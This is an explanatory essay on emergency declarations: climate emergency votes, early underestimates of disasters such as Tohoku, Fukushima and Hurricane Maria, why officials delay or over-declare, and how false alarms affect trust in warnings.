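Defenders of climate emergency declarations point to changes in how councils make decisions. The Climate Mobilization, a group that campaigns for declarations, describes communities that brought their net-zero dates forward from 2050 to 2040, 2035 or earlier, and that set up new procedures to keep climate change a priority across government. IGov, a University of Exeter research project that examined 237 declarations by UK councils, describes the declarations as part of a movement that also aims to put pressure on national government. On this view,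 a declaration succeeds if it gets councillors to discuss heating and buses at their next budget meeting, even though it provides no money for either.

The evidence on what followed the declarations is less encouraging. A review by the Environmental Law Foundation, a UK charity, found many good projects but concluded that in many cases "the action does not match the rhetoric". Local Government Lawyer's *Environmental law charity calls on councils to match action with rhetoric* reports that many councils had emissions targets without milestones or monitoring. Some of the fault lies with national governments. Bailey argues that councils need more powers and money from them, which a declaration does not provide.

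It is harder to establish whether declarations have cut emissions, because the councils that declare tend to be those that already cared about the climate. In the Australian state of Victoria, 39 of 79 councils had declared by the end of 2022, and 38 of the 39 belonged to regional climate alliances, according to Climate Emergency Declaration's *Beyond the words*. If emissions fell faster in those 39 places, the cause might be the alliances or the voters rather than the declarations. A cleaner national electricity grid would also lower emissions whether or not a council had declared. A convincing study would have to compare councils with similar politics, budgets and earlier plans, and councils that don't monitor their emissions can't supply the data.

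Critics also argue that declaring an emergency can take the place of acting on it. A council gets praise on the day of the vote but pays to insulate its buildings years later, perhaps under different councillors. The Environmental Law Foundation warned that declarations could become "worthless political statements". The argument is plausible, but the councils with the weakest plans might have done no more without a declaration.

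Nissen and Cretney, whose research in New Zealand was reported by NZ Herald, heard concerns that the language of emergency might not support an inclusive, long-term response. One person told them that climate change was not like a fire, after which everyone goes back to normal. A related fear is that governments could use an emergency to rule by decree or silence opponents. The council declarations give little cause for that fear because they confer no powers. There is more cause for it when a national government declares a climate emergency under a law that grants real powers, especially when nobody can say what would end the emergency.

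### Measured and unmeasured declarations

Famine findings and climate emergency declarations both have almost no legal force. To find a famine, the IPC has to show that the data have crossed set thresholds, while a council needs only a majority vote to declare a climate emergency.

A clear advantage of declaring an emergency by vote is that it doesn't depend on measuring harm. Darebin's councillors could declare a climate emergency in 2016 without waiting for a set number of deaths from heat or floods, and nobody could stop them by keeping surveyors from collecting data. For a danger that grows over decades, a declaration that required measured harm would come even later than a famine finding.

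A declaration that anyone can make at any time carries little information. Reporter.gr's *Ενδείξεις υποχώρησης του λιμού στη Γάζα* reports that by December 2025 the IPC had confirmed famines in only five crises in 15 years. Donors can therefore infer from a new confirmation that a place is in unusual trouble. More than two-thirds of British councils, by contrast, have declared a climate emergency, so one council's declaration doesn't show whether its residents face more danger than their neighbours, or whether the council is doing more about it.

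Measured criteria also make it possible to show that a declaration is wrong. Israel can challenge the IPC's data because the IPC has said what its famine finding depends on, and the IPC could lift the finding in December 2025 because the numbers had changed. It is much less clear what evidence would lead a council to withdraw its climate declaration.

A trigger could use grain prices, clinic admissions and rainfall instead of deaths, because they give warning months earlier. The word "famine" could still be kept for the worst cases. A council could do something similar by publishing its emissions each year next to the figure it had promised, and setting a date for someone outside the council to compare the two.

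## Why are disasters often rated too low at first?

A trigger based on measured harm fires late if the first measurements are too low. The table shows official figures that rose far above their first values between 24 minutes and eight months later.

| What officials rated | Early figure | Later figure | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of the earthquake off Japan, 11 March 2011 | 7.9 | 8.8, finally 9.0 | About 47 minutes (to 8.8) |
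| Tsunami forecast for Miyagi | 6 m | Over 10 m | 24 minutes |
| Tsunami forecast for Iwate | 3 m | Over 10 m | 41 minutes |
| Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident, on a scale from 0 to 7 | 5 | 7 | 25 days |
| Deaths from Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico | 64 | 2,975 | 8 months |

### Instruments with a ceiling

The 2011 Tohoku earthquake struck at 2:46 p.m. The Japan Meteorological Agency tries to warn the coast within about three minutes, because a tsunami can arrive that quickly. It can't simulate the waves in that time, so it looks up the earthquake's location and estimated magnitude in a database of more than 100,000 simulations run in advance (*First Results of the 2011 Off the Pacific Coast of Tohoku Earthquake*, 2011). If the magnitude estimate is too low, the forecast wave heights will be too low as well.

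The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster caused by the 2011 Great East* (2013) explains why the fast method put the earthquake's magnitude at 7.9 instead of 9.0. The method relies on the strongest shaking with a period of up to about five seconds. Above magnitude 8, a bigger earthquake produces much stronger long-period waves, but its short-period waves are hardly stronger, so the estimate levels off, or saturates. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so an earthquake of magnitude 9.0 releases about 45 times as much as one of 7.9.

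A second method includes the slow waves and normally takes 15 minutes. It failed that day because the shaking exceeded the range of most of the seismometers it used. The agency did not obtain a magnitude of 8.8 until about 50 minutes after the earthquake, using data from stations around the world.

By then the agency had raised the forecast twice, using measurements of the sea itself. At around 3:10 p.m. a GPS buoy 10 km off the city of Kamaishi recorded a rapid rise in sea level. Four minutes later, the agency raised its forecast to more than 10 metres for Miyagi and to 6 metres for Iwate and Fukushima. At 3:30 it extended the highest forecast to Iwate and a long stretch of coast to the south. The tide gauges also had an upper limit, because the tsunami wrecked some of them. The gauge at Ofunato recorded 8 metres before its data stopped, and surveyors later found traces of the waves up to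 16 metres high nearby.

The agency had accepted the figure of 7.9 partly because researchers expected an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that area. Anchoring, the psychologists' term for staying too close to a first number, explains only a little of the agency's delay, since its staff had no better magnitude to switch to and acted within minutes of the buoy reading.

Anchoring may have mattered more on the coast. The agency thinks the first forecast may have led some people to believe the seawalls would hold and to leave late. It also announced the first waves its gauges detected, some only 0.2 metres high, which may have had the same effect. The South China Morning Post's *Lessons from Japan's 2011 tsunami help save lives in latest earthquake* quotes an official from Iwaki, where about 460 residents died. He said many people had not heard the broadcasts, the waves were bigger than expected,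 and many people went back after the first one. About 20,000 people died or went missing in the disaster, but nobody knows how many would have lived if the first forecast had been right.

### Evidence that arrives later

The tsunami also flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. On 18 March Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, provisionally rated the accident level 5, an "accident with wider consequences", on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). *Fukushima-Daiichi Events Provisionally Rated INES Level 5* (Dalton, 2011) attributes the rating to damage to the reactor cores, the loss of cooling and rising radiation at the edge of the site. On 12 April NISA raised the rating to level 7, which only the 1986 Chernobyl accident had reached before.

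A regulator needs different information to rate an accident at level 7 than at level 5. It can see within days that a plant has lost its cooling, but for level 7 it has to estimate the total radioactivity released, expressed as an equivalent amount of iodine-131, and the readings for that estimate take time to accumulate. Japan's industry ministry (METI) based the new rating on information obtained after 18 March, according to its *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011). The European Nuclear Society gives the estimates as 130 petabecquerels of iodine-131 and 6.1 of caesium-137. A petabecquerel is a million billion radioactive decays per second.

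NISA raised the rating mostly to account for radioactive material that had already escaped, not because the plant had just become more dangerous. On the day NISA announced the higher rating, the IAEA (2011), the UN's nuclear agency, called the situation very serious but reported early signs of recovery in the plant's electrical power and instruments.

Part of the increase also came from rating the three reactors together. According to NucNet's *Fukushima-Daiichi INES Rating Increased To Level 7*, NISA first rated reactors 1, 2 and 3 separately, each at level 5, and then rated all three as a single event. Each level is meant to be roughly ten times as severe as the one below, so combining three equal accidents would add about half a level. The other level and a half would have to come from the new estimate of the release.

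NISA may also have had a motive to rate the accident low, since it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. But missing data would have produced the same early rating, so the rating is poor evidence of concealment.

### Counting only certified deaths

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017. The government's death toll rose from 16 to 34 on 4 October and reached 64 by 29 December. It stayed there until August 2018, when the government raised it to 2,975 based on a study the governor had commissioned, George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*.

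The toll was low mainly because of the rules for counting, according to the study. The government counted a death only if the certificate linked it to the storm, which in practice meant deaths from collapsing buildings, flying debris, floods and drowning. Someone who died weeks later because a hospital had no power would usually not count. Most doctors had no formal training in completing death certificates, and few certificates mentioned the hurricane. Some doctors told the researchers that linking a death to the storm seemed too subjective, or that they worried about legal liability.

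The researchers avoided the certificates' causes of death altogether by estimating excess deaths, the number above what would have been normal. They modelled deaths from July 2010 to August 2017 by age, sex, season and how developed each municipality was, then projected the model forward as if there had been no hurricane. They also allowed for the 8 per cent of the population that had left the island by February, because a smaller population should have fewer deaths. From September 2017 to February 2018:

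16,608 recorded deaths − 13,633 expected deaths = 2,975 excess deaths (95 per cent confidence interval 2,658 to 3,290)

The same calculation for September and October alone gives 1,271, so the government's count was already far behind by the end of October. The hurricane had damaged the registry's offices, and the average time to register a death rose from 12 days to 17, but officials could have noticed the gap even with imperfect records. *Use of death counts from vital statistics to calculate excess deaths* estimates 1,085 excess deaths using only preliminary counts through October. The registry's staff also saw that daily deaths were well above the usual 75 or so.

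Many Puerto Ricans suspected a political motive. Some of the local leaders the researchers interviewed thought the government was withholding information to avoid blame, and the public saw the sudden jump on 4 October as manipulation. The study gives a more ordinary explanation, which is that the recording of deaths often collapses after a disaster and then catches up. There is better evidence that doctors had an incentive to underreport because they feared liability, though only a few of them mentioned this.

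An outbreak's official count can lag for the same reason, as the count of confirmed Ebola cases did in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in May 2026.

### Do first ratings usually run low?

The WHO's situation reports for 23, 24 and 25 January 2020 described the new coronavirus's global risk as "moderate". The agency later corrected this to "high" and admitted an error, according to the Jakarta Post's *Confusion as WHO corrects China virus global risk level* (2020). WHO's *Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Situation Report* (2020) of 28 January attributes the error to the wording of the earlier reports. It states that the assessment had been "high" since 22 January, and the WHO says it used that version to brief its Emergency Committee. If so, the committee knew about the high rating when it declined to recommend a declaration on 23 January, but a government that relied on the situation reports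 would have had the wrong rating for three days.

Studying only famous disasters also makes first ratings look worse than they are. Suppose an agency gives 200 storms a first rating of level 3. Of these, 20 turn out to be level 5, 20 turn out to be level 1, and the other 160 are level 3. The agency's ratings are right on average, but anyone who studies only the 20 worst storms will find that it underrated all of them.

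Many early ratings were too high. The 2009 influenza pandemic proved milder than feared, and the Famine Review Committee lowered its 2024 famine warning for northern Gaza after about three months. One estimate of deaths from Maria was also probably too high. The Harvard Gazette's *Chan School study estimates significant death toll in Puerto Rico following Hurricane* describes a survey of 3,299 households that put excess deaths by the end of 2017 at 4,645, more than twice what the George Washington University study later found for the same period.

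A proper test of whether disasters are rated too low at first would compare the first and final ratings of every event of a given kind, including those that caused little or no harm. The closest large studies compare official death tolls with excess deaths, which doesn't show how ratings changed. *Short-term excess mortality following tropical cyclones in the United States* (Parks, Kontis and colleagues, 2023) estimated excess deaths for 179 storms, covering the month of each storm and the month after, and compared some of these estimates with official figures.

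| Hurricane | Official deaths | Estimated excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew, 1992 (Florida) | 44 | 40 |
| Katrina, 2005 | 1,170 | 1,491 |
| Irma, 2017 | 97 | About 1,200 |

The gap is very small for Andrew and very large for Irma, although the estimate for Irma is so uncertain that its range includes zero. Parks and colleagues list political and bureaucratic motives among the possible reasons for low counts, but did not test whether they played a role.

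The gap grows when researchers count deaths over a longer period. *Mortality caused by tropical cyclones in the United States*, which covers 501 storms, attributes 7,000 to 11,000 deaths over 15 years to the average storm, compared with an average of 24 in government statistics. Officials could not have reported the larger number at the time because most of those deaths had not happened yet.

Some kinds of first figures seem more likely to be too low than others. A count of confirmed deaths starts at zero and almost always goes up, so an early count is nearly certain to be too low. If an instrument has reached its maximum reading, any error can only be an underestimate. A forecast can be too high or too low, and there is no good evidence that disaster forecasts are usually too low.

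### Ranges, provisional ratings and worst-case rules

Some agencies now publish a range for the death toll. *Estimating and Characterizing COVID-19 Deaths, Puerto Rico, March–July 2020* (Azofeifa, Valencia and colleagues, 2021) used confirmed and probable deaths as the lower bound and excess deaths as the upper bound. A range keeps a slow confirmed count from being the only official figure. But a wide range gives officials little to plan with, and people tend to repeat the number in the middle. The Harvard survey's range ran from 793 to 8,498, but even its lowest value was 12 times the official toll of 64, which was enough to show that the official toll was wrong.

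A provisional rating lets a regulator publish early and correct itself later, as NISA did. But the public may mistake the correction for a new disaster. Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Japan ups Fukushima nuke crisis severity to 7, same as Chernobyl* (2011) compared the two accidents in its headline, although NISA estimated that Fukushima had released only about a tenth as much radioactive material as Chernobyl. Both were rated 7 because the top level has no upper limit. A provisional rating is also of little use to people who have to act before it is corrected, like those on the coast of Miyagi.

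Since March 2013, when an earthquake may be of magnitude 8 or more and its size is uncertain, the Japan Meteorological Agency has based its first tsunami warning on the largest earthquake considered possible in that area. It corrects the warning after about 15 minutes. The agency reasons that a power cut may stop a second warning from reaching people, so any error in the first should be on the high side.

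The first warning under this rule describes the expected waves as "Huge" or "High" instead of giving metres. The agency's outside experts had disagreed about this, and Asahi Shimbun's *Agency to issue tsunami warnings based on worst-case scenarios* reports that some thought it more effective simply to tell people to run to higher ground. While a major warning is in force, the agency also withholds observed heights of a metre or less on the coast and announces only that it is "currently observing". This avoids falsely reassuring people with a report of a 0.2-metre wave, but it keeps accurate information from the public, which may be hard to defend if the large wave never comes.

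The other drawback of the worst-case rule is that people may evacuate for waves that turn out small. For one possible earthquake, the worst-case plan would put the Pacific coast from the Tokyo region to Okinawa under a major warning. In November 2016, a magnitude 7.4 earthquake hit the same area as in 2011. *Bitter Lessons of Japan's 2011 Tsunami Put to Use With Latest Quake* (Lies, 2016) reports that coastal residents evacuated well before the waves arrived, which were much smaller than in 2011. The worst-case rule would not normally apply at that magnitude, so the evacuation is better evidence of general caution since 2011 than of the rule's drawbacks.

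Better instruments can reduce the need for such a rule. The agency has installed 80 seismometers that can record very strong shaking without saturating. It has also developed a method that would have given a magnitude of 8.8 within 140 seconds in 2011, inside the three minutes it allows for the first warning.

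## Why do officials postpone declaring an emergency?

Officials sometimes suspect an emergency, have the power to declare one and still wait, so better measurements would not have prevented every late declaration. They may fear losing trade or votes, admitting a mistake, or taking on duties they can't meet. They may also want better evidence, which can be a good reason to wait.

### Lost trade and tourism

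On 20 September 1994, a hospital in the Indian city of Surat admitted seven patients with what looked like pneumonia, and two of them died within a day. The patients' sputum contained rod-shaped bacteria resembling those that cause plague. Officials could have waited a week for a laboratory to confirm an outbreak, but they declared one immediately. Cash and Narasimhan describe the losses that followed in *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases*.

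As many as 500,000 people fled the area. Within a week, countries across Asia and the eastern Mediterranean had stopped flights to and from India. Several Gulf states stopped importing Indian food, and Italy embargoed all Indian goods, although the WHO had asked governments not to restrict travel or trade. India lost at least 2.2 million tourists that season and, by most estimates, more than $2 billion in total.

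India reported 876 cases of plague and 52 deaths. WHO investigators found evidence of a limited outbreak in Surat, but an Indian institute later reported that no case met the WHO's laboratory standard for plague. In *Diary*, Marqusee (1994) quotes a business magazine that accused doctors and officials of making a "presumptive diagnosis".

Peru had suffered similar losses after reporting cholera in 1991. Laxminarayan (2007) estimates that it lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the disease itself cost in health and productivity. Peru's health minister said "nothing compares to the loss of markets". Yet according to Cash and Narasimhan, commercially imported food had never caused a documented cholera outbreak.

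The cases of India and Peru show what other governments had to fear from reporting an outbreak, but because both countries reported theirs, they don't show whether that fear caused delays. Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* (2019) examined how quickly governments reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. It found evidence that unwillingness to report, and not just weak surveillance, caused delays. Governments had reason to worry, since about a quarter of states imposed travel or trade restrictions in response to H1N1 in 2009 and to Ebola in 2014.

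A change in Saudi rules provides another test of whether governments report fewer outbreaks when reporting could harm their citizens. After a meningitis outbreak at the 1987 Hajj, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated and reportedly focused on travellers from countries where the disease was common. A government that reported cases could therefore make travel harder for its own pilgrims. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) tracked reports from 54 African countries. From 1989 to 1995, the share of countries reporting any meningitis fell by about five percentage points a year relative to the earlier trend.

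Reporting of measles, which the Saudi rules didn't affect, did not change significantly. With measles as a comparison, the estimated fall in meningitis reporting shrank to 3.4 points a year and became less certain. The fall was much larger outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries with a history of outbreaks, probably because countries inside the belt could not credibly claim to have no cases. The researchers caution that this kind of data cannot prove causation.

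Failing to report an outbreak can also cost a country money, because trading partners may restrict imports if they suspect it is hiding one. In Laxminarayan's model, a government has less reason to report outbreaks, or even to look for them, when its partners relax these precautionary restrictions.

### Elections, embarrassment and new duties

Leaders may expect few votes for preventing a disaster. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* compared US government spending with election results and found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness, even though each dollar spent on preparedness avoided about $15 in damage. The study didn't examine emergency declarations, but an early declaration may also win few votes because voters don't see the harm it prevented.

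Elections can encourage officials to act quickly once the damage is visible. In *Make It Rain?*, Gasper and Reeves studied US county election results from 1970 to 2006. They found that voters punished presidents and governors for severe weather damage but reacted far more strongly to how officials responded.

Fear of admitting failure is harder to document, because officials rarely write it down. According to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*, China's health ministry reported 300 SARS cases to the WHO on 11 February 2003 and later acknowledged that the outbreak had begun 87 days earlier, on 16 November 2002. Embarrassment may explain some of that delay, but officials could also have feared harm to trade, and doctors first had to recognise a new disease.

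A declaration can also create duties. When India notified the WHO of plague, it began examining departing travellers for symptoms and fumigating cargo at every port, although its port cities had no cases. During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, US officials avoided the word "genocide" partly because they feared using it would oblige them to act. In Valencia, the dispute over confining people to their homes reportedly also delayed the phone alert.

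### Waiting for better data

Some officials who ask for proof do need it. In the rough medians that Bruckner and Checchi found, the declaration came about a week after laboratory confirmation, as one would expect if authorities were waiting for a test.

Waiting for a test result is useful only if the result could change the decision and will arrive in time. In Surat, waiting another week might not have settled much. Cash and Narasimhan write that staff had collected specimens so poorly that laboratories could not have grown the bacteria from most of them.

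Outsiders can find it hard to tell a sincere request for more data from an excuse to delay. It helps if officials say in advance which result would lead them to declare an emergency and by what date they will decide even without the data, because otherwise they can always ask for one more test.

### How sure should an official be?

A simple rule gives the probability at which an official should declare an emergency. Call the cost of a false alarm F. Call the cost of a missed warning M, counting only the harm that a timely declaration would have prevented. If the probability of the event is p, the average cost of each choice is:

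- Declare: (1 − p) × F
- Stay silent: p × M

Declaring is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as:

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose society loses 1 from a false alarm and 99 from a missed warning. The threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), so officials should declare an emergency as soon as its probability passes 1 per cent. But if the official who decides would personally lose 1 from a false alarm and only 4 from a missed warning, their own threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 per cent. The two thresholds are comparable even if the official's losses are in reputation and society's are in lives and money, because each depends only on how large the loss from a false alarm is relative to the loss from a missed warning.

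Between 1 and 20 per cent, the official does best by staying silent and society does best if they speak. Imagine 100 occasions on which the probability is 10 per cent:

| Policy | Errors | Cost to society | Cost to officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always declare | 90 false alarms | 90 | 90 |
| Never declare | 10 missed warnings | 990 | 40 |

If the probability starts at 1 per cent and doubles every day, the self-interested official declares more than four days late.

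Even an official who followed society's threshold perfectly would often appear wrong. Of 100 declarations made at a probability of exactly 1 per cent, about 99 would be false alarms.

The rule leaves out the value of waiting for information. Suppose the probability of real danger is 10 per cent and a perfectly reliable test will take one day. If a needless declaration does 1 unit of harm, declaring now does 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 units of harm on average. If a day's delay adds 5 units of harm when the danger is real, waiting does 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 units on average, so it is better to wait. If the delay adds 20 units, waiting does 2 units on average and the official should declare now. The case for waiting is therefore weaker when the harm grows faster.

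The rule also covers only two options, a full declaration and silence, when a milder warning might do much less harm if it proved wrong. A false alarm could make people ignore the next warning, which would raise F. Nobody can estimate M well for a kind of disaster that has never happened. A declaration can also prevent the event it warns of. If an early vaccination campaign stops an epidemic, for example, the declaration may look like a mistake.

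### Who gets the blame?

The gap between 1 and 20 per cent comes from invented numbers, but officials have faced consequences for both kinds of error. In 1976, the US government began a national vaccination campaign after a new swine influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. Officials stopped the campaign after some vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis, and the director of the CDC lost his job. Critics blamed him for both the alarm and the vaccinations, so it is unclear what would have happened to him if he had only issued a warning.

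In August 1976, the authorities in Guadeloupe evacuated more than 70,000 people from around the volcano La Soufrière. The evacuation lasted for months, the major eruption they feared did not happen, and scientists argued publicly about whether it had been necessary. In Colombia, scientists had mapped the danger from Nevado del Ruiz weeks before it erupted in November 1985, but nobody evacuated the town of Armero in time. Mudflows buried the town, more than 20,000 people died in the disaster, and survivors blamed the government.

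After an earthquake killed more than 300 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, prosecutors accused six scientists and a civil protection official of having wrongly reassured residents beforehand. The trials are often mistakenly described as punishment for failing to predict the earthquake. A court convicted all seven of manslaughter in 2012. Two years later, an appeal court cleared the scientists but upheld the official's conviction and shortened his sentence. Before the earthquake, the authorities had reported a local technician to the police for spreading alarm with his own predictions.

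According to *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)*, the WHO's 2009 H1N1 declaration drew criticism for causing unnecessary fear, and several member states did not follow its recommendations. Some critics also alleged that drug companies had influenced the WHO, though an independent review found no evidence of wrongdoing. After the 2014 Ebola epidemic, reviewers criticised the WHO for responding too slowly and suggested that a faster, better coordinated response might have prevented most of the 11,000 deaths. Margaret Chan was Director-General during both crises. The criticism over H1N1 could have made her more cautious during the Ebola epidemic, but the sequence alone doesn't prove it.

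Officials have faced the harshest penalties when people died and the warning was late or wrong. China dismissed its health minister and the mayor of Beijing during the SARS epidemic, and an Italian official ended up with a criminal conviction. So officials do not suffer more for false alarms than for missed warnings.

An official's threshold for declaring an emergency can still be far too high. An official can lose their job only once, whether 200 people die or 20,000, so the personal penalty for a missed warning doesn't grow in proportion to the harm. People can also usually tell who issued a false alarm, while responsibility for failing to warn may be spread over several offices. We can't judge the size of this imbalance from the famous cases, because they are famous partly because somebody took the blame.

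In experiments, people tend to judge a harmful act more severely than a failure to act that does the same harm, which gives officials a reason to hold off on declaring an emergency. Baron and Hershey (1988) found that people also judge decisions by their results, even when they know what the decision-maker knew at the time. Officials can therefore be blamed for a reasonable decision, whether they order an evacuation and no flood comes or stay silent and one does.

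McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011) asked people to assign blame for terrorist attacks that the government had failed to prevent. Blame depended on how severe and upsetting the attack was, but hardly on how likely it had been. An official therefore has more reason to fear missing a frightening but unlikely danger than a likely but undramatic one.

The public may also forgive false alarms more readily than officials expect. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* (Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 997 residents of Kyushu, a flood-prone region of Japan. When a flood warning proved false, people tended to feel less angry and less sad, and more pleased and at ease.

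People who lose money may be less relieved. In August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake, Japan issued its first advisory that a much larger one had become more likely, though the risk remained low. *Thousands cancel trips in Japan after megaquake alert* (Gulf Times) reports that at least 9,400 people cancelled hotel bookings in western Kochi, a loss of about 140 million yen ($948,000). The advisory expired a week later without the feared earthquake (Dengler, 2024, *Japan's megaquake alert is over*). Because the loss fell on hotels rather than on the agency that issued the advisory, an agency in that position might underestimate F unless the hotels complain loudly enough.

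### Declaring too readily

Fear of blame can also make officials exaggerate. WYSO's *To Dodge Blame, Officials Prepare Public for Worst* (2011) describes experiments conducted after the attacks of 11 September 2001. People thought terrorists were more likely to use a truck bomb than a hijacked plane, but they were much more concerned about blaming the government for failing to stop a hijacking. If an official expects a missed warning to harm them 999 times as much as a false alarm, they will declare an emergency when its probability reaches 0.1 per cent, which is a tenth of society's threshold in the earlier example.

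Officials may also gain from declaring an emergency. A US governor who requests a disaster declaration, for example, may gain federal money. Such a gain reduces F, and if it outweighs the embarrassment of a false alarm, F becomes negative. The official then benefits from declaring an emergency however unlikely the danger is.

New powers can be a stronger temptation to declare an emergency. In June 1975, India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, obtained a declaration of emergency less than two weeks after a court had invalidated her election. Her government jailed opponents and censored the press, and the emergency lasted 21 months. In 2019, President Trump declared a national emergency at the Mexican border to get money for a wall that Congress had refused to fund in full.

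Even an emergency that starts with a real attack can be hard to end. France declared one on the night of the November 2015 attacks in Paris and kept it in force for almost two years. Parliament repeatedly voted to extend it, then wrote some of its powers into ordinary law. In the United States, presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979.

These examples show who has a reason to abuse emergencies, though not how often governments do so. Gandhi gained power from her declaration, and Trump gained funding. The officials in Surat gained nothing comparable and exposed their country to heavy losses. Making declarations easier is therefore much safer when they only warn people than when they let a government detain them. When a declaration does confer powers, a legislature can limit the danger by making them expire unless it votes to renew them, though the French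 case suggests that legislators may keep renewing them.

### Making it safer to declare early

Legal protection could lower an official's threshold for declaring an emergency by reducing the penalty they face for a false alarm. If that penalty fell from 1 to 0.25 while the penalty for a missed warning stayed at 4, the threshold would fall from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent. A law that reduced both penalties in the same proportion would leave the threshold unchanged, so the protection should cover warnings given in good faith but not negligent silence.

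The swine flu campaign of 1976 shows that legal protection can be both useful and dangerous. Vaccine makers could not get insurance, so Congress made the federal government responsible for claims against them. That allowed the vaccinations to go ahead, but they turned out to be unnecessary.

There is better evidence that rewards increase reporting. After a large meningitis epidemic in 1996, the WHO helped set up a scheme that supplied subsidised vaccine to countries whose weekly cases had crossed a set threshold. Laxminarayan and colleagues found that the share of African countries reporting cases then rose by about six percentage points a year relative to the trend in the 1980s, with no similar rise for measles. The WHO introduced a standard reporting method at the same time, which may explain some of the increase. But the new method should have helped most in the meningitis belt, and the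 increase was larger outside it.

The researchers measured whether countries reported any cases in a given year, not how quickly they reported them, so the vaccine may have made governments more honest without making them report much sooner. Still, the scheme rewarded reporting with vaccine that helped control the disease, and the threshold made it harder to claim vaccine for an outbreak that didn't exist.

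Compensation for lost trade would be far more expensive. Cash and Narasimhan suggest that the World Trade Organization administer funds, on the WHO's recommendation, for countries that suffer losses after an outbreak. Covering India's losses in 1994 would have taken about $2 billion, and paying only part would leave a government with some reason to stay silent. Stopping other countries from imposing needless bans would be cheaper, but the WHO had no power to do that in 1994 and still has none.

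Published criteria can protect an official who follows them, especially if the public has accepted them before a crisis. *People Endorse Harsher Policies in Principle Than in Practice* reports six experiments with 3,484 US adults about policies on punishments and rewards. People were more willing to accept a policy's mistakes before they happened than afterwards. If they feel the same way about warnings, an agency should explain in advance how many false alarms to expect. But criteria offer little protection if officials apply them inconsistently. In *WHO Declarations of Public Health Emergencies Need to Better Use Expert Advice*, Pielke criticizes the WHO's Emergency Committees for this, among other things.

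Sharing a decision spreads the blame, but it may also lead everyone to wait for someone else to act. *Decision biases and heuristics among emergency managers*, a survey of US county officials, found that managers' choices depended partly on what they thought neighbouring counties were doing, so a single county could hasten or delay declarations by others. Members of a group may also be influenced by their employers' concerns. Pielke counted 19 members on the WHO's COVID-19 committee in 2020, at least half of whom worked for national governments. The sheriff at Oroville avoided this kind of delay by asking for reasons not to evacuate, so anyone who wanted to wait had to argue for it.

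Openness reduces delay by making it riskier for officials to stay silent. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* links internet access and a free press to faster outbreak reporting, and *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* finds a similar association with civil liberties. Freer countries may also have better laboratories and communications, so openness may not fully explain these associations. Openness can also make it more expensive for a country to report an outbreak. Within three days of the first hospital admissions in Surat, the media were reporting plague, and television soon showed people in cloth masks fleeing the city. Importers stopped taking Indian goods before their governments had announced any policy.

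## Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

When a danger is rare, most alarms from even a good detector are false, so people have many chances to learn to ignore them.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any week. A detector catches 95 per cent of these events, but it also goes off by mistake in 1 per cent of quiet weeks. Over 100,000 weeks, we would expect:

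| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Quiet week | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

The detector is right in 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9 per cent.

People often confuse two measures of the detector's mistakes. The false alarm rate is the share of quiet weeks with an alarm, here 999 / 99,900, or 1 per cent. The false alarm ratio is the share of alarms that are false, here 999 / 1,094, or 91 per cent. An engineer might quote the rate, but people living near the detector would notice the ratio, because they would hear a false alarm about every two years and live through a real event about every 19.

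Catching every event would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, to 9.1 per cent. Reducing false alarms to 0.1 per cent of quiet weeks would raise it to 49 per cent. Waiting for two such detectors to agree would raise it to about 90 per cent if their errors are independent, but the pair would miss about ten events in a hundred instead of five.

An alarm that is right 9 per cent of the time can still be worth acting on, because an official following the F / (F + M) rule might act at a probability of 1 per cent. But warnings are useful only if people keep responding to them.

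### The evidence from tornado warnings

The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if nobody observes a tornado in the warned area while the warning is in effect. About three-quarters of its warnings were false in the periods researchers have studied. Some of those false warnings were for storms that were dangerous anyway or produced a tornado just outside the warned area.

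*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties in parts of the country with different false alarm ratios, using tornadoes from 1986 onwards. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher, even after allowing for tornado strength and warning time. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio went with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. However, the study could not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning. In hilly, wooded country, for example, tornadoes may be harder for spotters to confirm and for residents to see coming, which could raise both the false alarm ratio and the death toll.

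Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, studied trust as a possible link between false alarms and casualties. They found that false alarms and missed tornadoes were both associated with lower trust in the Weather Service, and that people with less trust were less willing to act on a future warning. The warning was hypothetical, so the answers show only what people intended to do.

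The result for missed tornadoes matters because forecasters can reduce false alarms simply by requiring stronger evidence before they issue a warning. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that they had done this without becoming more skilled, so they missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms was still worthwhile. But if missed tornadoes also damage trust, requiring stronger evidence may help less than it appears to.

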